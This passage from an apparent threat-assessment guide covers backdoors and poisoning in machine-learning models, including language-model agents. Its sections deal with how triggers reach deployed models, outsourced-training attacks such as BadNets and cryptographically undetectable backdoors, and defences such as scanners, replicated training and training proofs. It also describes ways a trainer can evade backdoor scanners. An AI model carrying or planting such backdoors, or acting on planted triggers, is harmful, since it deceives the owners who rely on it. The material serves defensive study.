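| How the owner makes a new version | What happens to earlier poison |
|---|---|
| Trains from scratch on the whole archive | The model learns it again each time |
| Trains from scratch on recent data only | It disappears once the poisoned items are too old to include |
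| Fine-tunes the same downloaded model again | Any backdoor in the download comes back |
| Continues training the current model on new, clean data | It may fade or persist, as in the experiments above |

Suppose the organisation with the spam filter rebuilds it every Monday from the last 12 months of mail. Poison that arrives in one week of January stays in the training data until the following January. If the filter used only the last four weeks of mail, the attacker would have to send more poison every four weeks. An owner who finds the poison has to delete it from the archive and also rebuild the model from a clean starting point, because the model in use has already learned from it.

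### Who has to act while the model is in use

If the effect survives, the assessor should work out what still has to happen for the attack to succeed, and who could make it happen.

| What the attack needs | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that the attacker inserts | A rare string on a web page that an agent reads | The attacker, or somebody who passes on the attacker's text |
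| A trigger that occurs naturally | A file path containing a company's name | An ordinary user, without knowing it |
| A chosen input, unaltered | A rival's bid arriving at the spam filter | Whoever normally sends that input |
| Nothing special | A filter that has become inaccurate, or a chatbot biased towards a product | Any user |

An attacker who can't query a model may still be able to trigger a backdoor by writing something the model will read, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to rule out a backdoor because the public has no access. An organisation's spam filter reads email from anyone, and an internal agent may read support tickets or web pages that outsiders wrote. To simulate this, Hu and colleagues put a rare string inside material such as a ticket excerpt, a chat message or a log, next to an unrelated task. The backdoor worked on 10.5% of prompts, about as often as when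 the string stood alone in the request (12.5%).

With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't have to send anything. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked about as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0%) as on those that had (92.2%), so an attacker wouldn't need to know the victim's exact folders. The owner can't strip such text from requests, because the agent needs it to do its job. An assessor should look for predictable text in the system's normal inputs, such as company names, product names and standard folder names.

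Query access matters when the attacker has to read the model's answer. An attacker stealing a hidden prompt, for instance, has to collect the output, and Zhang and colleagues assumed one who could ask several times and keep the most revealing answer. The script-running backdoor works only if the agent is allowed to download and run a script. Limiting the agent's permissions, or having a person confirm risky commands, can block the attack whatever the trigger is.

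For a targeted attack, the rival's bid also has to reach the filter while the effect lasts. If the owner uses a four-week window and the bid arrives two months after the poison, the attack fails even if the poison worked at first.

Where a trigger is necessary, a rough estimate of how often the backdoor will act is:

activations per day = inputs per day × share containing the trigger × success rate per input

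If an agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, 0.5% of them contain the trigger, and the backdoor works one time in ten, the backdoor will succeed about once a day. This calculation has to use the success rate for a single try. Hu and colleagues' figures for 32 tries would make the result far too high.

### Triggers in the physical world

A trigger on a real object has to keep working as the view of it changes. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, say that attacks on driving systems, including backdoors, must work in different weather and light, and over a wide range of distances and angles as the car moves. A sticker on a road sign that is 20 pixels wide in the camera image at 10 metres is only 5 pixels wide at 40 metres. By the time the sticker is large enough for the model to detect, the model may already have classified the sign correctly.

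Many cars also combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a trigger makes the camera's model miss a pedestrian, another sensor may still detect the person. The other sensors are less likely to correct a misread speed limit, because radar can't read the number on a sign.

Experiments on driving systems show how much these conditions matter, although most of them attack an unpoisoned model by changing what its sensors receive. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe several:

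- **Light:** Sunlight reflected from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Reflective patches on signs caused errors at night, when headlights lit them, but did nothing by day.
- **Angle:** A printed pattern hid pedestrians from infrared detectors across a range of viewing angles.
- **Several sensors:** One attack deceived systems that combine cameras with lidar, by making the false signal consistent with both.

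These results don't measure how often a backdoor trigger would succeed, because they come from clean models, which haven't learned to respond to one. They do suggest that a daytime test can miss an attack that works only in headlights, and that a high success rate on stored images doesn't establish that a trigger works on a road. In most image experiments, software pastes the trigger into each picture at a convenient size, with no glare, blur or dirt.

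A better test uses a printed trigger on a real object and the car's own camera and software. It should vary distance, angle, speed and light, and measure how often the car makes the wrong decision. Counting errors in single camera frames is less useful because the system may combine many frames before it acts.

### VillainNet and the settings of the deployed model

Some backdoors also depend on how the system runs the model. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studies SuperNets, large models that contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller sub-networks with shared weights. The system switches between sub-networks as conditions change. In the paper's example, a self-driving car uses a slower, more accurate sub-network while moving slowly in a storm, then switches to a faster one in sunshine.

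At inference, the VillainNet backdoor activates only when the image contains a coloured square and the system is using the sub-network that the attacker chose, or one much like it. Ordinary poisoning spread the backdoor to almost all the sub-networks, because they share weights, so Oygenblik and colleagues changed the training procedure to penalise the backdoor in sub-networks unlike the target. The attacker must control the training to do this. A supplier, an insider or malware on the training servers might have that control, but somebody who only posts images online would not.

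On small photographs and traffic signs, the attack succeeded 75–99.9% of the time in the targeted sub-network. In the other sub-networks compared, its success rate was mostly close to that of random guessing. There were exceptions, including one test in which it succeeded 72.3% of the time in the largest sub-network, which wasn't the target.

Testing one sub-network would therefore usually miss the backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues calculate that a tester who picks sub-networks at random would have to try 66 on average, ranging from 15 to 250 depending on the version of the attack. They measure success on images that already contain the trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger could need much more work.

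An owner can test the sub-networks that the car will use instead of choosing at random. The attacker needs to target one of these, and the owner can identify them from the software that selects them. If the car uses only 20, the owner can test them all. The attacker can widen the backdoor to cover more driving conditions, but this makes it easier to find. When the researchers let it spread to sub-networks that need similar amounts of computation, an average of 59 in 1,000 had the backdoor, compared with 15 when they limited it to those sharing the most weights with the target.

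The attacker also has to know how the car selects sub-networks. The researchers assume a skilled attacker could learn this by reverse-engineering the software. They acknowledge that linking a sub-network to a real driving situation remains difficult. They tested the attack only on stored images with the square already added, not on vehicles.

Georgia Tech's news item about its researchers' work, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes attackers who take control of a taxi in the rain and threaten its passengers. That goes much further than the experiments, which measured wrong labels on images. A misread sign could cause a crash, but it wouldn't let anybody steer the car. An assessor should rate the effect that the researchers measured.

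Numerical precision is another setting to check. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that act at one precision and stay inactive at another, whatever the input. Their unusually large weights make them easy to spot, but subtler versions exist, such as poisoned adapters that quantization activates. The assessor should list every precision, sub-network and hardware type that the owner uses, and check that the tests covered each combination in use. Changing any of them later requires new tests, even if nobody has retrained the model.

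## When someone else trains the model

In the cases so far, the owner ran at least the last stage of training. If another party runs all of it, that party can deliver any model it likes instead of the one honest training would have produced, which is called model replacement. A hired trainer can do this directly, whereas a hostile participant in federated learning has to outweigh the other participants.

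### Three degrees of outsourcing

"Outsourced training" covers several arrangements, which give the provider very different amounts of control.

Sometimes the client only rents computers, and writes the training code, supplies the data, chooses the settings and starts the run. The provider owns the machines, so it could in principle change anything on them, including the weights during training. But it would have to tamper with a program it didn't write, and the client can keep logs and saved copies of the partly trained model and repeat part of the run elsewhere. The client also depends on whoever supplies the software that executes the training. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, showed that a compromised third-party component of that software can alter the model without changing the client's script or data.

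With a managed training service, the client uploads data and picks settings, and the provider's own code does the training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe the most closed version, in which the client never receives the weights and can only send requests to the finished model. They list what a dishonest provider could do:

- It could charge for three passes over 100,000 examples and make one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work.
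- It could start from a cheaper base model than the contract names.
- One of its employees could add backdoor examples to the training set and delete them after training.
- Once the model is in use, it could serve a different model or rewrite individual answers.

A contractor who delivers a finished model often chooses the training method as well. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider this much harder to guard against than buying computing power alone. If the client has prescribed an exact procedure, someone can check whether the provider followed it, but a client that pays for expertise has no such procedure to check against.

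| Arrangement | What the client decides | What the provider could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | Code, data, settings | Anything on the machines, but only by tampering with the client's program |
| Managed training service | Data and some settings | The data actually used, the base model, the amount of training and the weights; also single answers, if it hosts the model |
| Contractor with a finished model | The specification and the acceptance test | Everything that the specification and the test leave open |

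### Does a hostile trainer need anything at inference?

There is a simple argument that an assessor who finds that outsiders can't reach a model's inputs has learned nothing about the risk from a hired trainer. The trainer already holds the data, doesn't have to work within a limit on how many examples they can poison, and can return any model that fits the specification. That includes a model whose harmful behaviour needs no action by the attacker during use, such as a spam filter that always rejects mail from one company.

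Most researchers assume that the attacker must still act after the model is trained. In the outsourcing scenario of *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the trainer keeps the trigger and uses it after the client has deployed the model. Grosse and colleagues likewise designed their survey on the premise that an attacker must submit inputs to exploit a backdoor. These assumptions describe the usual attack, but a trainer could build a backdoor that doesn't fit them.

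The argument is right about the training data but goes too far about inference, because three obstacles remain.

**The acceptance test.** The client usually accepts the model if its accuracy on held-back examples reaches a threshold. The gap between that threshold and the accuracy honest training would have reached limits how many errors the trainer can add without failing the test. Suppose an honestly trained spam filter would classify 98% of messages correctly, and the client accepts anything above 97%. A filter that misclassifies a fifth of all mail will fail, but one with extra errors on just under 1% of mail will usually pass. In an organisation that receives 10,000 messages a day, that is nearly 100 extra wrong decisions a day, on messages the trainer chooses.

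The size of the gap depends on where the threshold came from. It can come from the client's knowledge of the field, a simpler model the client trained itself, or a service agreement (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, *BadNets*, 2017). The simpler model is likely to leave the widest gap, since the client presumably hired a trainer to do better than that. A trainer can also use the gap to hide plain cheating, such as skipping training.

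Fine-tuning by the client may weaken any behaviour the trainer planted, but a trainer who expects fine-tuning can prepare the model for it. Retraining from random weights would remove the planted behaviour, provided the client still has clean data. Few clients will do this, because they would be repeating the work they paid for.

A model's output depends on its input, the settings it runs under and sometimes a random draw. It can't depend on the date or the sender unless the input contains them. So even an attacker with complete control over the training needs something that distinguishes the occasions on which the model should cause harm from the rest.

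The trainer can choose a mark that ordinary users supply, such as a company's name. The mark must be rare enough for the model to pass the acceptance test, which isn't difficult. If it occurs in one message in 1,000, a test on 2,000 messages will contain about two of them, and two errors lower the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. At 10,000 messages a day, the same mark sets off the behaviour about ten times daily. The trainer gives up only control over when this happens, and to regain it, the trainer must itself get a mark into the input, as an outsider would.

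A provider that also hosts the model can tamper with its answers without poisoning it or needing a trigger in the input. The provider knows which account sent each request and when, so it can alter a single answer, and it can serve a clean model while the client is testing.

The table compares an outsider who poisons data with a contractor who delivers a finished model.

| Condition | Outsider | Contractor |
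|---|---|---|
| Getting enough poison into training | Needed | Not needed |
| Control over labels | Needed for some attacks | Not needed |
| Passing the owner's tests | Needed | Needed, and the main obstacle |
| Surviving later training | Needed if there is any | Needed if there is any, but the contractor can prepare for it |
| Access to inputs during use | Needed for triggers that only the attacker would supply | The same |
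| Something that marks the occasion | Needed for selective harm | Needed for selective harm |

### BadNets

BadNets, the first demonstration of a backdoor planted by a hired trainer, introduced the traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed-limit signs. In its scenario, the client fixes the number of layers in the network, their sizes and the functions between them. The trainer may add data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand, but can't attach a separate trigger detector, because the client would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether the client's network had enough capacity for both the normal task and the backdoor.

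Gu and colleagues first tried to train a network to read any handwritten digit as the next one up when a small bright pattern appeared in the corner of the image. The network did this for more than 99% of marked digits. Its error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of an honestly trained network. They report that the attack worked even when marked images made up only 10% of the training data. A trainer can easily add that many, though few outsiders could.

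The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images from US roads in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note. Adding mislabelled images with a trigger to the training data created the backdoors.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without the trigger | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
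| Accuracy on speed-limit signs without the trigger | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

A client that looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three models. But with the bomb as the trigger (second row), the model's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, which a client that tested each class separately could have noticed.

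Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which is the model's own score for its answer on that one photograph. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Poison Machine Learning Engines* reports this as "95% accuracy", which would be a much stronger result.

### What survived a new task

In a second scenario, a user downloads the US model and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The user keeps the layers that extract features from the picture and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

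| Model behind the Swedish classifier | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| US model with a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 20-fold | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker and less specific form. When the sticker was present, the Swedish classifier's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the honestly trained model's on the same pictures, but the sticker didn't make it mistake one particular sign for another.

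The 25% loss reported in the paper's summary comes from the strengthened version. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the US model that became active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons. An attacker who can only add training data can't do this. The change also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 4.4 points below the honestly trained model's, so a user with a strict threshold might have rejected the result. The test also favoured the attacker because the user left the layers containing those neurons unchanged. Gu and colleagues didn't report what happens if the user retrains the whole network.

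Hyrum Anderson, a data scientist at the security company Endgame, told SecurityWeek that such an attack was clearly possible but that its danger was debatable. Anderson said most practitioners train their own models or use a few trusted providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is a fair point about the intentions of large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose, but it is much less reassuring about a small contractor. It also doesn't rule out a single dishonest employee.

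Anderson also mentioned an attacker who intercepts the client's order and returns a different model, and thought this would take considerable skill. Someone would have to check the model to notice the swap. On a then-popular model-sharing site, Gu and colleagues found a model whose file didn't match its published hash. They suspected a harmless update, but none of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

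### Can a trainer hide a backdoor from every test?

BadNets passed an accuracy test, but a better test might have exposed it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

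A backdoor in this sense has two parts: a training method that produces a model together with a key, and a method that uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the output changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows. What the tester can see makes a big difference:

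- **Without sight of the weights**, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers call this black-box access.
- **With sight of the weights**, the tester gets the complete model and the training data. This is white-box access, and hiding a backdoor from such a tester is much harder.

For the first case, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer builds a signature check into the classifier, and any input with a valid signature gets whatever output the trainer wants. A tester without the key will practically never find a valid signature. If forging one takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security standard, it would take about 10²² years at a billion inputs a second.

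This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

The second case needs a network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer tampers with the random draw but otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the client's own data. The tampered weights look like ordinary random numbers but conceal a pattern that flips the decision when added to an input.

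To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one version of the network, finding the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second version, which uses a more common type of neuron, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables. If somebody found a fast method for either problem, the corresponding proof would no longer apply.

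The white-box backdoor requires no poisoned training examples. An auditor could confirm that all the training data was clean and that the trainer ran the right code, but still miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. They can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. A client would notice if it fine-tuned this frozen model for a new task, because the model would learn nothing, or if it had specified the number of layers. Their more worrying observation is that the signature backdoor, in most natural designs, already resists this kind of training. Whether the white-box backdoors can be made to resist it is an open question.

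These proofs don't show that a hostile trainer can cause harm that is both undetectable and needs no action during use. If the model misbehaved on inputs that occur in normal use, enough ordinary test inputs would reveal the difference. An undetectable backdoor therefore has to have no effect on practically all ordinary inputs, and somebody with the key has to prepare the input that triggers it. The spam filter that always rejects one company's mail works without anyone preparing an input, but anyone who thinks of testing that company's mail will find the problem.

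### The July 2026 result

The white-box proof of 2022 applies only to testers with limited computing power and to networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that work in networks with many layers. A tester who sees all the weights can't reliably detect these backdoors, even with unlimited computing power.

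The reason is that the honest and the backdoored training methods produce almost the same range of models with almost the same probabilities. The gap between them is called the total variation distance, d, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a coin toss decides which of the two models a tester receives, the best possible test gives the right answer with probability

(1 + d) ÷ 2

At d = 0.01 that is 50.5%, hardly better than guessing. In the theorem, d is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of values in the input and m is the smaller number that the first layer passes on. The backdoor is therefore harder to detect when the first layer compresses its input more.

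The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer compresses the input with random weights from a bell-curve distribution, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs by very much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The second condition excludes many familiar models. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes normally has to discard information in its later layers, which violates the condition. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers that other software can use to compare pictures.

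This backdoor leaves the output almost the same after a large change to the input, whereas the one in the loan example produced a different decision after a tiny change. Somebody with the key could alter a picture considerably, and a system that compares embeddings would still treat it as the original. That could cause false matches or missed detections, but the attacker still has to submit the altered picture and can't pick an arbitrary output for a given input.

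Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that comes comparably close, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. In small tests on a single layer, the secret pattern brought the layer's output to within a few ten-billionths of zero. Of three search methods that didn't use the key, the best got no closer than 0.03 to 0.13.

This comparison exposed a weakness in the 2022 construction based on lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an attacker without the key can do better than the trainer can with it. The backdoor remains hidden, but the key gives its owner no advantage because that type of network is easy to fool without it.

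Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on a complete network using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The demonstration shows that the method runs, but falls well short of the theorem's guarantee. The first layer reduced 784 values to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. Taken at face value, that would let a tester with unlimited computing power be right up to 79% of the time. The researchers leave the exact distance for practical sizes to future work. They acknowledge that the very strong backdoors in their experiments are no longer statistically undetectable, although they think it plausible that every efficient test would still miss them.

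### What the proofs say about real contractors

The theorems show what a skilled and hostile trainer could do. They don't measure how often trainers do it, and none of these papers describes a real contractor who planted such a backdoor. The proofs of undetectability also don't cover a contractor who simply adds mislabelled examples, as in BadNets. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by poisoning data to be detectable in general, because existing statistical methods pick up the traces. The neurons that responded only to the sticker in BadNets are one such trace, although Gu and colleagues found them using a trigger they already knew.

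The white-box theorems also don't cover most models in use. Developers of large language models and image classifiers normally train every layer, which would overwrite or at least disturb a pattern in the initial random weights. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to language models but consider it far from practical, since even the honestly trained models in that work must contain deliberately scrambled code.

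*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) comes closer to practice, with a backdoor that can be added to already trained image classifiers. It proves that an efficient tester can't distinguish a model with both the backdoor and random noise added from a copy of the original with only random noise added. A client that holds the original model could still see that someone had changed the weights, and would then need to find out why.

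The client can also exploit the attacker's need to alter an input. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs, which cancels the effect of small alterations. But the client has to know roughly how large the alterations are, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

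The black-box theorem has far fewer restrictions and applies to classifiers of any design. The client of a managed service that never releases the weights can only test its classifier as a black box, so it can't rule out a signature backdoor, however many test inputs it submits. It can still judge whether input prepared by someone with the key could ever reach the model. For example, a loan classifier that reads applications from the public is exposed. A classifier that sorts readings from the client's own sensors isn't exposed if nobody else can influence those readings, but the provider could still have given it harmful behaviour that needs no trigger.

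## Checking a model that someone else trained

The ways a client can check a trainer's work vary widely in the resources they need. Testing the model on held-back data takes almost none, and scanning it for traces of a backdoor takes little more. Paying other providers to repeat part of the training can more than double the bill, and a cryptographic proof of a training step can take a thousand times as long as the step itself. The client can also remove some backdoors without looking for them, which takes few resources but works only if the data follow a simple pattern.

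### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test on held-back data catches models that perform poorly overall, including those whose trainer skipped work. The test data must stay secret and resemble the inputs the model will receive. Even then, the test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor activated by a rare trigger.

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share p of ordinary inputs, and the client tests n of them. The chance that the test contains no trigger at all is

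(1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one message in 100,000 and the client tests a spam filter on 2,000 messages, there is a 98% chance that none of them contains the trigger. The client would need about 300,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Even if one of the 2,000 messages contained the trigger and was misclassified, that error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. For a filter that is 98% accurate, the choice of test messages alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.3 points. If only the attacker would supply the trigger, a bigger test doesn't help, because no ordinary message would contain it.

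The client can learn more from the same data by measuring each class separately and by inserting possible triggers. For example, it could take 1,000 legitimate messages, replace the sender's company name with that of each supplier in turn, and count how often the filter changes its decision. A trigger that normally appears in one message in 100,000 is then tested 1,000 times. This method finds only triggers that the client thinks of.

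If the provider hosts the model, it could also serve a clean one during the test. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a way to prevent this. The provider first sends a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. The client chooses the test data only after receiving it, and the provider then has to prove that the results came from those weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a test text of 512 tokens, they estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. They added up timings of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

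This gives the client a test score it can trust, but the score covers only the inputs tested. The provider could switch models after the test unless it attaches a proof to every later answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports very different speeds for such proofs. One research system takes close to 15 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, whereas the vendor Attestable reports 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model.

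### Scanning for backdoors

Many scanners for image classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the model put any picture into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, they report a backdoor. This method assumes that triggers are small and that the backdoor is strong.

A hostile trainer can evade scanners that search for a planted trigger. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) trained on the backdoored examples at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, and Neural Cleanse, a widely studied scanner, then missed half of the models. Such scanners also raise false alarms. *DISTIL* (2025) explains that the search often finds noise that happens to fool the classifier, and the scanner reports it as a planted trigger.

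For language models, the search has far too many possible phrases to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow it down by getting the model to reveal its own poison:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often repeat their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
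2. It collects the phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary requests. A phrase is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the request, and if the output becomes more predictable and very different from usual.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But that is a small sample of clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

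Even a low rate of false alarms matters if few models have backdoors. Suppose one model in 100 has one, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. In 1,000 models, it would flag about nine of the ten with backdoors and about 50 clean ones. The client therefore has to follow up each alarm, which is easier with this scanner because it outputs a phrase to try.

Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss other types. The company recommends it as only one of several defences. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

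*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no defender can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" already has something like a backdoor, along with countless others that are just as harmless. Microsoft's results are evidence against the strong version of this claim, since its scanner works without information about the attacker's aim. But the argument still applies to subtle behaviour, such as a slight preference for one supplier, which is hard to tell apart from the effects of an ordinary instruction.

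Some scanners give only a hint of what triggers a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger contained the word "deployment", and the method's top results included the phrase "you are now deployed". None of the phrases it found set off the backdoor, but a tester could have used them to guess the trigger.

The client can also examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A related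 test for whether a model had a backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes.

A trainer who knows about the scanning method can defeat it. When Khilar added the scanner's score to the training as a penalty, the scanner failed on every model and the backdoor still worked every time. Scanning weights is also harder in larger models. Khilar cites earlier work on poisoned adapters in which a detector separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it gave the poisoned model the higher score in only 65% of clean-poisoned pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

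A clean scan rules out careless or ordinary poisoning in models of the sizes researchers have tested. It is weak evidence that a skilled trainer who knows which scanner the client will use has not poisoned the model, and no evidence that the model is free of provably undetectable backdoors.

### Replicated training

Jia and colleagues check the training itself by having several providers repeat parts of it. The client has to prescribe the data, the network, the settings and the starting weights, so that honest providers should all get nearly the same result. The method works as follows:

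1. The client divides the training into parts of, for example, 2,000 steps. A main provider trains the whole model and returns the weights after each part.
2. For some parts, chosen at random, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers too.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. One measure, called Zest, hides random pieces of some reference pictures and records how each model's answers change.
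4. Honest models differ only through chance effects, such as the order of the examples, so the distances between them are all small and similar. The client finds the tightest group of distances and assumes that it comes from honest providers.
5. A statistical test checks whether the main provider's distances fit that group. If they don't, the client treats that part of the training as tampered with.

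In the main experiment, eight of 16 providers planted backdoors, each in a different way. Over 15 runs with different settings, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's summary presents 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but the detailed results suggest that the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest provider.

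The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones don't work together. It needed about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, whether there were eight providers or 22. It can work even when most providers are dishonest, because different backdoors change the model in different ways, so the dishonest providers' models don't form a tight group. If the dishonest providers all plant the same backdoor, their models do form a tight group, and the client may trust that group if it is at least as large as the honest one. The client should therefore check that the providers are independent, since two companies may rent the same machines.

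Few clients can hire eight providers, but Jia and colleagues also identified the one dishonest provider among three by sending each of them the same job five times. This works only if most of the providers are honest.

The client can save money by repeating fewer parts. If it repeats m parts of k steps each, out of T steps in total, with n providers, then:

chance of checking any given step = m × k ÷ T

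extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1)

Suppose a run has 45 parts of 2,000 steps, and the client repeats nine of them with eight providers. Each step then has a 20% chance of being checked, and the extra work is 126,000 steps, compared with 90,000 in the run. If the comparison always recognises tampering, a trainer who tampers with only one part has an 80% chance of escaping detection. But a backdoor tends to fade if the trainer doesn't reinforce it, so the trainer may need to tamper with more parts, and tampering with five reduces the chance of escaping to 31%. The client shouldn't reveal which part is the last, because a backdoor planted there has no time to fade.

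Trainers who knew about the method, and even which reference pictures it used, failed to make their backdoored models behave enough like honestly trained ones. But if the client compared raw weights instead of behaviour, a trainer could sometimes avoid detection by using a low learning rate. The method also failed when the client chose a learning rate ten times higher, because the honestly trained models then differed too much from one another.

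Most of the tests used image classifiers. In one test on sorting news articles, the method judged all five providers correctly. Zest works only for classifiers, so the method can't yet check the training of a model that writes text.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is evidence that a stated procedure, run on stated data, produced the delivered model. In the simpler form, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used in between. The client then reruns the training for a few of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this method to show who did the computation behind a model.

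Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined why forgeries are possible. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes how some forgers invent the series of saved weights first, then construct training data and a program that appear to lead from each set of weights to the next. The attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) also depends on altering the dataset. A client that supplied the data should be able to block forgeries that rely on altered data by comparing the records with its own copy.

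*Proof-of-Learning* treats a forgery as worthwhile only if it takes less computation than honest training, but a trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to use more. The client also has to accept small differences in the weights, because identical training on different hardware gives slightly different results. A patient trainer may be able to hide a backdoor within those differences.

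Cryptographic proofs leave no such room. The trainer turns every calculation in a training step into equations, commits to the data and weights, and proves that all the equations hold. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or the weights. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is very slow:

| System | What the trainer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
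|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024), as reported by Liang and colleagues | Full training steps | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | Steps in training an adapter | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Steps in training an adapter | Not stated | 17–31 seconds per step |

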